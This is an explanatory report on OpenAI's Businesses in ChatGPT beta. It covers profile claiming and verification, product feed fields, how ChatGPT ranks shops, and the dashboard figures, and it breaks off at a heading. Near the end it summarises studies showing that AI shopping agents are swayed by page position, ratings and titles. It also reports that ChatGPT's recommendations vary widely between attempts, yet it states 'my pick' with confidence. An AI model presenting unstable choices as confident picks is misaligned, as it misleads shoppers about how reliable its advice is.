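# Businesses in ChatGPT: OpenAI's Business Hub profiles and Business Agents

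## What OpenAI launched and what led to it

Businesses in ChatGPT is a beta programme that OpenAI opened on 10 November 2026 and that has been free so far. It lets a company take charge of the page about itself that ChatGPT users can open, keep its details and product data current, and see some figures on how often it comes up in ChatGPT's answers. Certain American companies can also publish their own chat assistant inside ChatGPT.

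Companies had seen little of what ChatGPT told people about them. According to the trade magazine Adweek, as reported by 喻 (2026) in *OpenAI推出“Businesses in ChatGPT”测试版*, brands had mainly relied on third-party tools to learn whether ChatGPT mentioned them. OpenAI now supplies some of this information from its own records.

### The parts, and who can use them

Companies do most of this in Business Hub, a web portal where they claim their business profile, the page users can open from a ChatGPT answer. Once OpenAI verifies the claim, the profile shows a blue check (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*). The company can then edit its details, and a retailer can add a product feed, a structured file or data connection listing products, prices and availability.

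Business Hub also displays total mentions and website clicks, along with recurring topics. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Business Profiles and Customer Agents to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI shows these only after activity reaches set thresholds and does not share customers' individual conversations.

The Business Agent is optional. OpenAI's product page, *Businesses in ChatGPT*, describes it as a company's own assistant, which answers from the company's product and policy information under guidelines the company controls.

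Profiles are available far more widely than agents. A company can apply for a profile in any market where ChatGPT operates, EconoTimes reported, whereas only eligible e-commerce and online-service firms in the United States can have an agent. But Makhana Mornings' *Claiming a business in ChatGPT is not buying visibility* (2026), written for Indian readers, says local stores and restaurants can claim only an existing US listing. By that account, a restaurant in Mumbai cannot claim a profile yet, while an online shop in the same city may qualify if OpenAI supports a way of verifying it. OpenAI plans to add markets and business categories but has given no dates.

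The agents did not reach everyone on launch day either. On 16 November, Schwartz (2026), who edits the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, wrote in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* that some people were starting to see the feature, though he did not have access himself. He included an example of an agent from the pet-supplies retailer Chewy.

Business Hub and Business Agents were both free at launch, as Kanchwala also reported in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT*. OpenAI has announced no prices, but Benji Shomair, its vice president of monetization, did not rule out a paid model when the marketing publication Digiday asked.

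In its launch post, *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, OpenAI presents the beta as a way to reach the 1.2 billion people it says use ChatGPT each week. That figure includes users in every country and for every purpose, such as homework and coding, so it doesn't show how many people will open a business profile. It is even less informative about how many will use the agents, which are open only to US firms.

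The name is easy to confuse with ChatGPT Business, which is a subscription. That plan, called ChatGPT Team until 29 August 2025, gives a company's staff a shared ChatGPT workspace, according to the help pages in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*. The November beta is instead for a company's dealings with its customers.

### From a question to the retailer's site

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks ChatGPT for a waterproof jacket under $150 for a week's hiking. ChatGPT suggests a few jackets and names shops that sell them. She taps a shop to open its profile, which has a blue check if someone from the shop has claimed the profile and OpenAI has verified the claim. If the shop has published an agent, the profile also has a button for chatting with it.

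That chat is a new, labeled conversation, which OpenAI keeps separate from her original chat and from ChatGPT's own answers. 喻 lists product differences, features and shop policies as examples of what a user might ask about there. Our hiker might ask why another jacket costs $30 more, and whether she can return this one after wearing it in the rain. The separation matters because her answers now come from a different source. ChatGPT chose the shop, and OpenAI says that choice did not depend on anything the shop paid. The agent works from information supplied by the shop, which has an interest in selling her a jacket.

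When she decides to buy, the agent cannot take the order. According to 喻's summary of OpenAI's help centre, the agent cannot for now handle purchases, bookings or order lookups, and instead directs users to the merchant's website. She pays there through the shop's ordinary checkout. If activity has passed the threshold, the shop's owner can later see a total click count that includes her visit to the site, but cannot read what she asked ChatGPT or the shop's agent.

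A company can also pay for an ad that opens its agent directly, so some shoppers can skip the first half of this route. Many others will presumably be satisfied with ChatGPT's first answer and stop there. There are no public figures yet on how many shoppers go from answer to profile to agent to website, or on whether those who talk to an agent buy more often.

### Where the answers come from, and what a click is

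ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. The model can name a well-known retailer from its training, but what it learned may be months old, so it isn't a reliable source for prices. ChatGPT can therefore search the web and link to the pages it used. For shopping, it also has product data that merchants send.

Much of that data was already reaching ChatGPT before Business Hub existed. In March 2026 OpenAI expanded the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common technical format that lets merchants' systems exchange data with ChatGPT. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI launches visual product discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair among the retailers that had connected to it. Merchants on Shopify, the software that many online shops run on, were included automatically through Shopify's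 catalogue. Other retailers can submit a feed through Business Hub, though OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may use" what they send. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also cautions that claiming a profile does not influence ChatGPT's independent recommendations or guarantee better placement or sales.

Mentions, citations and clicks are easy to confuse. A *mention* is when the business appears in an answer, as when ChatGPT tells the hiker that a certain shop stocks the jacket. A *citation* is a link to a web page, such as the shop's guide to waterproof ratings, as the source of something in the answer. A *click* is when the user follows a link to the shop's site.

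Any of them can occur without the others. ChatGPT may name the shop without linking to anything, or cite the shop's guide and then recommend a competitor's jacket. A click records only that someone pressed a link, even if the page failed to load. Business Hub reports mentions and clicks as numbers. It also lists discovery topics, which are common themes from conversations in which ChatGPT cited the business's website. A company that treats all of these as one measure of "visibility" will misread its dashboard. OpenAI's counting rules also make the figures harder to interpret.

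### From in-chat checkout to Business Hub

In September 2025, a year before the beta, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout so that shoppers could pay without leaving ChatGPT. At first, US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans could buy from US sellers on Etsy, with Shopify merchants and multi-item carts to follow, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. The buyer confirmed the shipping details and paid the merchant in the ChatGPT app, as Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) explains, and the merchant handled delivery, returns and customer support. Walmart joined in November 2025 with about 200,000 products, according to Albu's *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026).

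Few other merchants followed. Shopify's president said at an investor conference on 3 March 2026 that around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, by the research firm Forrester, cites Shopify for a figure closer to 30 and climbing, given about a month earlier. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are a tiny share of Shopify's millions of merchants.

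OpenAI then withdrew the feature. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal to 4 March 2026 and describes it as "at least for now"; Retail Systems called it a pause. The Information, a technology publication, first reported the withdrawal, and OpenAI confirmed it.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that checkout was moving to apps, retailers' own services that run inside ChatGPT, because purchases could happen "more seamlessly" there. According to Retail Insight Network's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*, OpenAI also said that it would concentrate on search and product discovery, where it had seen early adoption. On 24 March, OpenAI added that the initial version had lacked the flexibility it wanted.

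These statements omit the feature's poor sales for its biggest retailer, Walmart. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told WIRED that conversion rates, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, were three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than for those that redirected to Walmart's website. *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (Axios, 2026) repeats the comparison. Because this was not a controlled trial, some of the gap may exist because people who click through to a shop's website are already readier to buy. Still, Walmart had the sales data and judged the result bad enough to end its pilot. It put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT instead, with payment in Walmart's system.

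OpenAI kept the part of shopping that comes before payment. Shopify told Forrester on 6 March that its merchants' products would continue to appear in ChatGPT, and on 24 March OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a more visual shopping service that let people still deciding what to buy browse products as images and compare them side by side. Transactions through apps also continued. The restaurant-reservation company OpenTable launched a booking option in ChatGPT on 10 August, and EconoTimes reported that it brought restaurants 190,000 diners in September.

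The first signs of Business Hub outside OpenAI also appeared in August, when the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas noticed early pieces of it. On 6 November he posted a screenshot of a banner that invited companies to "Claim your business in ChatGPT". Schwartz (2026) reported the find the same day in *OpenAI Creating ChatGPT Tools For Business For Analytics & Citations* and compared the tool to Search Console, the Google service that shows website owners how their pages perform in its search results. The banner offered companies a count of their mentions, a place to update products and details, and a business agent to answer customers' questions, all of which OpenAI launched on 10 November.

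Kaziukėnas described a daily chart of appearances and clicks, available only to businesses that had verified their ownership, for example by connecting a Shopify store. He found no data on users or their prompts, and no comparison with competitors. A company could therefore see its mentions rise or fall but not why, though he thought the numbers would be useful alongside outside tools that track prompts. The launch version adds the discovery topics.

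*OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (EconoTimes, 2026) links the beta to the failed checkout, based on Lacsina's Gulf News report, *ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles*. The order of events is consistent with the beta being a replacement for the checkout, as is OpenAI's talk of discovery in March. But the launch also fits OpenAI's growing advertising business, which in September had begun testing ads that open a chat with a company's agent.

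OpenAI is still pursuing payments. Three days after the beta opened, International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reported on a service that lets eligible US subscribers link credit cards to AI agents, which then shop for them. The user approves each transaction with a biometric check. Unlike a Business Agent, which represents the seller, these agents act for the buyer. For now, a Business Agent still has to send the hiker to the shop's website to pay for her jacket.

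## Claiming and verifying a business

Before the hiker's jacket shop can correct its details or publish an agent, someone has to claim its profile. OpenAI checks whether that person controls something that belongs to the shop, such as its phone number, and who they are. Makhana Mornings notes that these are separate steps and that a successful claim does not bring the blue check by itself. For that, the claimant must also pass an identity check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. Guides tend to call both steps "verification", which makes them hard to compare.

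### Who can claim a profile

Profiles are open to eligible businesses wherever ChatGPT operates, but the eligibility criteria are less clear. According to OpenAI's sign-up page, quoted in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* (Rijo, 2026), eligibility depends on factors "including industry, location, and our verification and integrity checks". The integrity checks presumably look for fraud and impersonation, and the word "including" means OpenAI could refuse a business on other grounds. Whoever manages the profile must own the business or have authority to represent it. OpenAI also publishes a separate Businesses in ChatGPT policy, which is worth checking before starting if a company is in a regulated industry.

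The programme is open to more than shops. *How to Claim Your Nonprofit's Business Profile on ChatGPT* (Nonprofit Tech for Good, 2026) describes how Heather Mansfield claimed a profile for her marketing site for charities and found "Nonprofit Organization" among the categories. *How Crypto Companies Can Claim a ChatGPT Business Profile* (Stone, 2026) treats crypto exchanges and wallets as eligible too, but it is a guide, which is weaker evidence than a completed claim.

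OpenAI does not offer verification in every country where it offers profiles. According to Nonprofit Tech for Good, verification is available in the United States, Canada, many countries in Europe and Asia, and a few in the Middle East and Africa. Elsewhere, an organisation can claim its profile but cannot update it, so claiming it has little practical use for now.

The rules are also tighter for businesses that customers visit in person. At launch, stores and restaurants could claim only existing US listings, but OpenAI has since broadened its wording. *Should we claim ChatGPT Business Hub for our local clients* (2026), by RecoRadar, a company that audits how AI tools mention local businesses, quotes a version of OpenAI's help article from 1 December. That version said owners outside the US could claim some listings with the business's phone number or website domain. A restaurant in Mumbai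 may therefore be able to claim its listing if ChatGPT already has one. Otherwise, it will probably have to wait, because OpenAI says that adding a new local listing is "generally unavailable".

### From search to editing

Suppose the jacket shop's owner claims the shop herself. She signs in to ChatGPT with an account she intends to keep, since the claim stays with that account. She then opens Business Hub and searches for the shop. ChatGPT may well have a profile of it already, because OpenAI compiles profiles from sources across the web, including Google, Bing and Yelp, according to Nonprofit Tech for Good.

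If the shop sells online and has no profile, its owner can create one. Mansfield had to enter a website, postal address, phone number and type of legal entity, and OpenAI then saved the profile as a draft. OpenAI asks for the legal name on the company's registration documents and has a separate field for a trading name.

Next, the owner chooses how to show that the business is hers. Business Hub lists only the methods that apply to the listing. OpenAI reviews the claim and emails her its decision.

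Verification through Persona follows approval. *How to claim your business in ChatGPT* (Komando, 2026) advertises a "60-second setup", but that covers only the steps before OpenAI's review. Mansfield estimated 20 to 30 minutes for verifying both the organisation and herself.

Persona's requirements seem to vary. Mansfield describes uploading a government-issued ID, such as a driver's licence, and submitting a photo. Elizabeth Rule of the local-search agency Sterling Sky wrote in a forum post, quoted by RecoRadar, that her clients needed a video of their face, an ID such as a passport, and an EIN (the US tax number for employers) or another government business number. Both accounts fit OpenAI's help article, which says Persona "may ask" for business registration details, proof of authority or an ID.

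Until the owner passes verification, she cannot publish changes, connect a product feed, see the shop's figures or create an agent. If she is creating a new profile through Persona, OpenAI publishes it automatically on approval. She should correct any mistakes before then, because owners can delete only unpublished drafts.

Accounts differ on how much of the profile an owner can then edit. Komando lists the name, category, address or service area, hours, contact details, and products or services as editable. Mansfield, a week later, could change only her profile picture, cover image and "About" text. The type of organisation may explain the difference, since OpenAI built the product mainly for retail and Mansfield runs a site for nonprofits. Mansfield's account is more clearly first-hand, so a business outside retail may not be able to correct its opening hours.

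According to OpenAI's FAQ, a profile's administrator can add other people using the email addresses of their ChatGPT accounts. Map Observer's *ChatGPT Business Profile* (2026) says that profiles lack detailed permission levels for managers and an easy way to transfer ownership. Both sources could be right, since adding a colleague is different from transferring ownership. But OpenAI's instructions are the better guide, because Map Observer's article carries a "last updated" date two years before the product existed.

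### What each route proves

*Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (Schwartz, 2026), published on launch day, described two ways to claim a business: a text or call to its main number, or a DNS record. Two days later, Stone also listed a business email address and a Shopify store. All four methods show that the claimant has access to something the business uses, but not that the claimant owns the business.

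The phone route is the simplest. OpenAI sends a code by text or automated call, and entering it shows that the claimant had access to that phone's calls or messages at the time. Either an owner or a receptionist could do this. Similarly, entering a code sent to a business email address shows that someone can open the mailbox, which several employees may share.

The DNS route takes more work. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that computers use to find the server behind a web address. A domain's settings in this directory can include a short piece of text called a TXT record. OpenAI gives the claimant a particular text to add, then looks it up in the directory. If the text is there, someone with access to the domain's settings must have added it. OpenAI's *Domain Verification* describes the same technique for the company's other products.

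Adding the record is good evidence that the claimant controls the website, and a receptionist would be unlikely to have the necessary login. But many small firms have a web developer or an agency manage their domain. OpenAI's help article tells these owners to ask whoever manages the domain to add the record. In those cases, the record shows that the person who runs the website cooperated with the claimant.

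A merchant can connect a Shopify store from Business Hub or from Shopify's own admin pages, and OpenAI says this will "streamline verification". Shopify already passes eligible merchants' product data to ChatGPT, so the connection ties the claimant to a store whose products OpenAI can see. This is evidence that the claimant runs the store, but it does not establish any right to the brands sold there. OpenAI also warns that some features may require the Persona check even after a merchant connects Shopify or verifies a website.

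Existing enterprise customers and advertisers can instead ask their OpenAI representative to handle the claim. Dynamic Business' *OpenAI just made it free to claim your business a profile* describes this as a way to skip the Hub. OpenAI already has contracts and payment records for these companies, so the representative presumably knows who acts for them. This could lead to mistakes when an outside agency buys a company's advertising, because the agency may not have permission to manage the company's profile.

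### What the blue check means

The blue check means OpenAI has verified that an owner or authorised representative of the business manages the profile. It does not mean OpenAI has tested the business's products, and it does not guarantee that the business will honour its returns policy.

The check is most useful against impersonation. Stone recommends it to crypto companies because their field is full of copycat names and fake apps, and a stranger should find it hard to get the mark on an established exchange's profile. But a fraudster could register his own company under a similar name and present his real passport. Because he really would own the company, the identity check alone would not stop him, though OpenAI's integrity checks might. He would at least have to leave his name and face on file, which should deter some people.

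A profile with a check mark may also contain information that the business didn't write. Makhana Mornings interprets the terms to mean that a business controls the information it submits but not the whole listing, and that OpenAI can draw on other sources. If the hiker finds the wrong opening hours on a profile with a check mark, the mistake may have come from an old directory.

Mansfield thinks verification will probably make ChatGPT more likely to mention a nonprofit, but this is a guess and conflicts with OpenAI's statements about claimed profiles.

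### How a claim could go wrong

A thief could take over the jacket shop's phone number, for example by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card. The thief would then receive OpenAI's code and could pass the first step. The code could also reach the wrong person without any theft, if OpenAI has copied an out-of-date number from an old directory and someone else has that number now.

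Persona is the main obstacle for either of them. OpenAI says only that Persona *may* ask for registration details or proof of authority, so Map Observer goes too far when it argues that the face scan, ID and business number prevent the hijacking of listings that has long troubled Google. If Persona does ask for these documents, an impostor has to forge them. If it asks only for an ID and a photo, an impostor could submit his own, which would identify him but not show that he works for the shop. The protection then depends on OpenAI's review of the claim.

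A former agency that still controls the shop's domain can add the TXT record at any time, and it may have an old contract that looks like proof of authority. The owner can still try to claim by phone or email if OpenAI offers her those methods, but she should also get the domain back. Removing the agency's record may not be enough. In *Assistance Required for Managing Domain Verification Across Different Account Types*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user had verified a domain from a personal account and then could not verify it for a team account, even after deleting the TXT record. An error message sent the user to OpenAI's help centre. The post concerned an older OpenAI product, a profile for people who publish custom versions of ChatGPT, so Business Hub may work differently.

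If an agency employee claims a client's profile, the profile is tied to that employee's ChatGPT account and identity documents, which can cause trouble if the employee later leaves. RecoRadar and Map Observer both advise clients to claim the profile themselves and then give the agency access.

Two people may also claim the same business in good faith, such as former partners who each have a key to the shop and a login to its website. OpenAI evidently expects some claimants to contest a profile, because its help article refers to "disputing ownership". The article adds that a dispute does not change the profile's visibility, so an owner cannot count on one to hide an impostor's profile.

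It is unclear how OpenAI would choose between the partners. Apple's service for businesses won't accept a domain that another company has already verified, and the error message in the forum post suggests that OpenAI has applied the same rule elsewhere. The rule is easy to administer, but it favors whoever verifies first, which could be the impostor. Some apparent conflicts will be easier to resolve because a claim to a company's main brand does not cover its other locations, so a franchise owner and head office could each manage a different profile.

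A business with no website can't verify through DNS. A hairdresser in Ohio whom ChatGPT already lists could use her business phone instead. If ChatGPT doesn't list her, she may have no listing to claim. Map Observer points out that small businesses without organised paperwork may also struggle with the identity check.

### Problems reported since launch

None of the guides or first-hand accounts from the beta's first weeks reports a hijacked profile or a dispute between two claimants. This is only weak evidence that the checks work, because the beta is less than a month old and an owner who has never opened Business Hub might not notice that someone else has claimed her shop.

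The problems they do describe are mostly delays and technical faults. Komando reports, citing early testers, that shops with physical premises may be put on a waiting list, and Stone mentions the same list. Stone also warns that many DNS settings pages add the domain name automatically, so a claimant who types it in full creates a doubled address and fails the check. A new record can take time to appear, and he advises checking again later instead of adding a second one. He suggests opening Persona's secure link on a computer with a webcam if its check freezes on a phone.

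Stone also expects criminals to imitate the process, with emails that threaten to suspend a company's listing unless it "re-verifies" through a link. He reports no actual cases, but owners now have reason to expect requests for their passport and a picture of their face, which makes a fake request more believable. He advises owners to type chatgpt.com into the browser and open Business Hub from there.

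## How business details and product feeds reach ChatGPT's answers

Once the jacket shop's owner passes verification, she can upload its products, but ChatGPT may already have a price for the jacket. According to OpenAI's *Submit product feeds*, ChatGPT can use feeds alongside other retail sources and public web pages, so uploading a feed doesn't remove the other sources. A price can come from the shop's feed, from Shopify if the shop runs on its software, or from a web page, whether the shop's own or someone else's review.

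### Sending a feed

A product feed is a table with one row for each item a customer can buy, so a jacket in three sizes takes three rows. In the product section of Business Hub, the owner chooses the countries and currencies she sells in, then how to deliver the feed. She can upload it by hand, host it at a web address, or send it by SFTP, a standard method for transferring files securely.

According to OpenAI's *Overview*, a guide to feed delivery, a retailer should send its complete catalogue at least once a day, even if only one price has changed. OpenAI suggests starting with a sample of about 100 items. A small shop could handle the sample by hand, but few owners will want to upload a file every day, so most will need software to do it.

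### One jacket as a record

OpenAI's *Product feed schema* lists eleven required fields for each row. Nine describe the product and the offer, and two give countries. The table shows how the owner of a fictional shop might fill in the fields for a green jacket in size medium that normally costs $165 and is on sale for $139.

| Field | Value for the jacket | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `item_id` | RIDGE-GRN-M | Must stay the same when the price or stock changes |
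| `title` | Ridge waterproof jacket, green, size M | Should include the variant, in 150 characters at most |
| `description` | Hooded waterproof jacket with sealed seams | Factual plain text, 5,000 characters at most |
| `url` | Address of the jacket's page | Must be open to the public |
| `brand` | Fellside | Must match the product page |
| `seller_name` | Cedar Trail Outfitters | The seller making this offer |
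| `image_url` | Address of a photo of the green jacket | Must link directly to the image |
| `availability` | in_stock | One of five accepted values |
| `price` | 165.00 USD | The regular price, with a currency code |
| `target_countries` | ["US"] | Where the shop sells |
| `store_country` | US | Where the shop is |
| `sale_price` (optional) | 139.00 USD | Must be lower than the regular price, in the same currency |

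The strictest rule concerns stock. OpenAI accepts `in_stock`, `out_of_stock`, `pre_order`, `backorder` and `unknown`, and it rejects the whole row if the field is empty or contains anything else. For example, it rejects the jacket's row if the shop's software exports "available".

Other mistakes may get through, because OpenAI does not promise to reject every invalid value at upload. If the owner mistypes the sale price as 189.00 USD, OpenAI ignores it and uses the regular price. A shop whose software stores prices in cents has to convert them to dollars first, or its $165 jacket will be listed at $16,500.

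The sale price matters because our hiker asked for a jacket under $150. If the owner omits the sale price, the feed contains only the $165 price, and ChatGPT may leave the jacket out of its answer.

An empty optional field usually means "unknown", so an empty shipping price does not mean free shipping. The item's condition is an exception. OpenAI may treat a jacket with no stated condition as new, so a shop that sells used jackets should always fill this in. The owner can also supply a return window, the number of reviews and the average rating.

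The specification is still changing. The two country fields were optional in an earlier version and are now required, although OpenAI treats a standard upload as a US feed whatever the owner enters. The shared format covers only the United States, Canada and Mexico, and a retailer needs OpenAI's confirmation before using any market other than the US. An online shop in Mumbai may therefore be able to claim a profile but have no practical way to send a feed for Indian customers.

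### The Shopify route

A Shopify store doesn't have to build a feed, because Shopify gathers product information from eligible stores into Shopify Catalog. AI services can search the catalog for titles, descriptions, images, options, prices and availability.

Merchants can choose which of their data the Catalog reads and influence how it groups variants. They can also cut off ChatGPT's access, but they cannot leave the Catalog. Shopify does not guarantee that a product will appear in an AI answer, because each AI service controls its own ranking and wording.

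If ChatGPT shows a wrong price that came through the Catalog, the merchant has to look for the error in Shopify. OpenAI's support staff cannot manage a merchant's catalogue, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*. Merchants can also use Shopify's reports to see which queries they rank for across AI services, as Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026) announced in May.

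Retailers on other software may also have a shortcut, since OpenAI accepts feeds through outside providers such as Salesforce and Stripe.

### Goods that OpenAI excludes

A correct record can still be ineligible. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, last updated on 29 September 2026, bar these goods and services from its shopping features:

- pornography, sex toys and gambling
- illegal or regulated drugs, including cannabis, along with drug paraphernalia, prescription medicines and health supplements
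- alcoholic drinks, tobacco, nicotine products and smoking accessories
- guns, ammunition, explosives, self-defence weapons, dangerous chemicals and extremist merchandise
- counterfeit, pirated or stolen goods, fake documents, fraud tools, and products for evading laws or safety controls
- live animals, restricted wildlife products, and human remains or bodily fluids
- spyware, hacking products and covert tracking equipment
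- recalled or unsafe products
- personal data lists and purchased followers or likes
- services that payment networks often restrict, such as crypto sales, debt relief, bail bonds, timeshares and cruise tickets
- in-game currency and services that unlock or boost a user's accounts

Many of these are legal to sell. A wine merchant or a vitamin shop can't list its main products, while an outdoor shop could list its jackets but not its pepper spray. Crypto exchanges may be able to claim a profile but could not list crypto sales as products.

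OpenAI also prohibits merchants from misrepresenting prices or availability, and it reserves the right to remove a listing for any reason. The rule is presumably aimed at dishonest sellers, but a shop that often leaves old prices in its feed would also risk removal.

### From the record to the hiker's screen

When the hiker asks for a jacket, ChatGPT first chooses which products fit. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists three influences on that choice: product data and other content from merchants and third parties, what the model generates from its training before it looks at new search results, and OpenAI's own safety and product rules. ChatGPT also considers the user's request and anything relevant in its memory of earlier chats. Because the hiker gave a budget, price should count for more.

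Choosing a shop is a separate step. If the hiker selects the Ridge jacket, ChatGPT may show her several merchants that sell it. OpenAI says it ranks them by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the product's maker or main seller, but it does not publish how much each factor counts. Cedar Trail Outfitters could have the right jacket at a good price and still appear below Fellside, the brand that makes it.

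The first price a shopper sees usually belongs to the first merchant on the list, which may not be the cheapest. When she opens the product's details, ChatGPT tries to point out the lowest price it has and may label it "Best price". It can also shorten titles and generate labels such as "Budget-friendly", so the wording she sees may differ from the merchant's feed. OpenAI does not guarantee these labels.

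### Old prices and conflicting ones

Suppose the sale ends at midnight on Sunday and the shop's software sends its next feed at 2 a.m. For at least two hours, the feed price is still $139 while the shop charges $165 on its website. The owner can't prevent this by putting an end date in the file, because OpenAI does not use uploaded dates to change prices. OpenAI then has to process the new file, so shoppers may see the old price for even longer. OpenAI gives no figure for this delay but says it is working on faster updates.

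Removing a product can take much longer. If a row is missing from a new file, OpenAI keeps the last record for up to 14 days so that a failed upload doesn't erase a shop's listings. A shop that sells its last jacket and deletes the row could therefore leave the jacket marked in stock for two weeks. To avoid this, the shop can keep the row and change the stock field to `out_of_stock`, or switch off the product's search eligibility. Either change takes effect after OpenAI next processes the feed.

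Sources can also conflict. The jacket might be listed at $165 in the feed, $139 on the shop's website and $129 in a review from last spring. OpenAI treats the latest full feed as the "source of truth" for the shop's catalogue, but it does not promise that the feed will override web pages in ChatGPT's answers, and its feed guides give no order of priority among sources.

Shopping research, ChatGPT's tool for finding products, depends more on web pages than some other features do. It reads retailers' pages directly, and OpenAI warns that it can get prices and availability wrong. An owner who finds a wrong price in ChatGPT should therefore check her feed, her product page and any pages ChatGPT cites. The same goes for opening hours and other business details.

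OpenAI says the feed does not update a shopping cart or confirm a purchase, so the shop's live website still has to check the offer when the hiker tries to buy. An old price in ChatGPT won't normally make the shop sell at a loss, but the shop may well lose the customer.

### Whether a profile or feed brings more recommendations

Rijo noticed that OpenAI describes the value of feeds in two ways. In its launch post, OpenAI says feeds help people explore products "using the most accurate and up-to-date details". On the sign-up page, it says only that ChatGPT "may use this information to answer customer questions". The sign-up wording, which covers business details as well as feeds, is safer to rely on. OpenAI doesn't promise there that ChatGPT will use the information or recommend the business more often.

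OpenAI denies that claiming a profile has any such effect, but a feed could help indirectly. OpenAI says that a product's eligibility for search does not guarantee display, but it also lists price, availability and merchants' product data among the things that affect which products and shops appear. If ChatGPT had only an old price of $165 for the jacket, a feed with the $139 sale price could bring it within the hiker's budget. A feed may change very little for a product whose details ChatGPT already has right.

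Nobody appears to have published a test of either effect. According to Rijo, Shopify told investors in November that orders from AI searches had risen 3.3 times in a year, but it did not disclose the starting figure. More people shop with AI than a year ago, so the increase doesn't show how much Shopify Catalog contributed.

### Experiments on how AI systems choose products

The closest evidence comes from experiments with AI shopping agents, programs that choose a product for a shopper. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used a mock shopping page with eight products, in 500 versions for each product category. The researchers shuffled the products' positions at random, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added tags that marked products as sponsored, as an "Overall Pick" or as nearly sold out. Because the positions were random, any consistent preference for one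 part of the page had to come from position itself.

Agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini models chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time, according to a summary in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). If position had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

Ratings can matter even more. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) covers 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. In 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points. Price also had a strong effect, which grew when the competing products had equal ratings and in some of those cases almost completely determined the choice. The models were more easily swayed than human shoppers on every measure in the study.

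This is a reason for the jacket shop to fill in the optional rating fields if it has genuine reviews. Product titles may deserve some care too. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which weighs sellers' persuasive cues against differences in price, cites earlier work in which changing only an item's title made AI recommenders show it more often. It also cites a problem with price experiments, which is that changing a price may also change what the model infers about the product's other qualities. If a model infers that a $200 jacket is better made than a $100 one, for instance, the measured effect of price will include the effect of that inference.

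These results only partly apply to ChatGPT. The agents chose from a small set of products that researchers gave them, while ChatGPT first has to find the products. Merchants also can't control the order in which ChatGPT finds them, so the jacket shop can't act on the 77% figure. The models in the 2025 studies are also now old. The findings on ratings and price are more likely to hold, because OpenAI lists price and reviews among the factors ChatGPT may consider.

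*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT website itself. The researchers put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, asking each question three times on each service. On Google Search, they recorded the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some results. They also sent the questions to the two chatbots' APIs, the connections that software developers use. They worked from the Netherlands in September 2026, without logging in.

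ChatGPT's recommendations changed a great deal from one attempt to the next. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products they shared by the number of different products across both. ChatGPT averaged 0.178, compared with 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. At 0.178, two lists of five products share only one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT still sounded confident, stating a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something.

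The study's results are also a reason for caution about experiments that use an API, because the API was a poor stand-in for what shoppers see. When the researchers sent the same question to the ChatGPT website and the API moments apart, the two answers shared only 12% of their source websites on average. Some of that gap is ordinary variation, since two attempts on the ChatGPT website shared only 26%.

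Product review sites and other editorial sites made up about 57% of the websites ChatGPT displayed as sources, by the researchers' rough classification. TechRadar and Tom's Guide appeared most often. This suggests a good review may help a product in ways a feed can't, although the displayed sources did not necessarily influence the recommendations. The study provides little evidence about feeds because it took place before Business Hub opened, in a country that standard feeds don't cover.

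A retailer could test the effect of a feed by uploading a random half of its products, asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, and comparing how often products from each half came up. Asking once before the upload and once after would not show the effect, because ChatGPT's list would probably have changed anyway.

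## What the mention, click and topic figures count

Business Hub's dashboard has one tab for the brand and another for the Business Agent, each with seven-day and 28-day views, according to Everything-PR's *ChatGPT Business Hub* (2026). The brand tab shows total mentions, profile views and website clicks, a chart of mentions over time, and the top five discovery topics.

| Figure | What adds to it | What it leaves out |
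|---|---|---|
| Mentions | The business appears in a ChatGPT answer, though its name alone is not enough | The user's question |
| Profile views | Presumably, a user opens the business profile | Who opened it and why |
| Website clicks | A user clicks a link to the business's website | Whether the page loaded or the user bought anything |
| Discovery topics | ChatGPT cites the business's website in several conversations on a common theme | Conversations that mention the business without citing its website |

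The 28-day view is better for comparing periods because it always contains four of each weekday. A calendar month may have four or five Saturdays, so a shop that is busy at weekends would have to adjust for the difference.

### What counts as a mention

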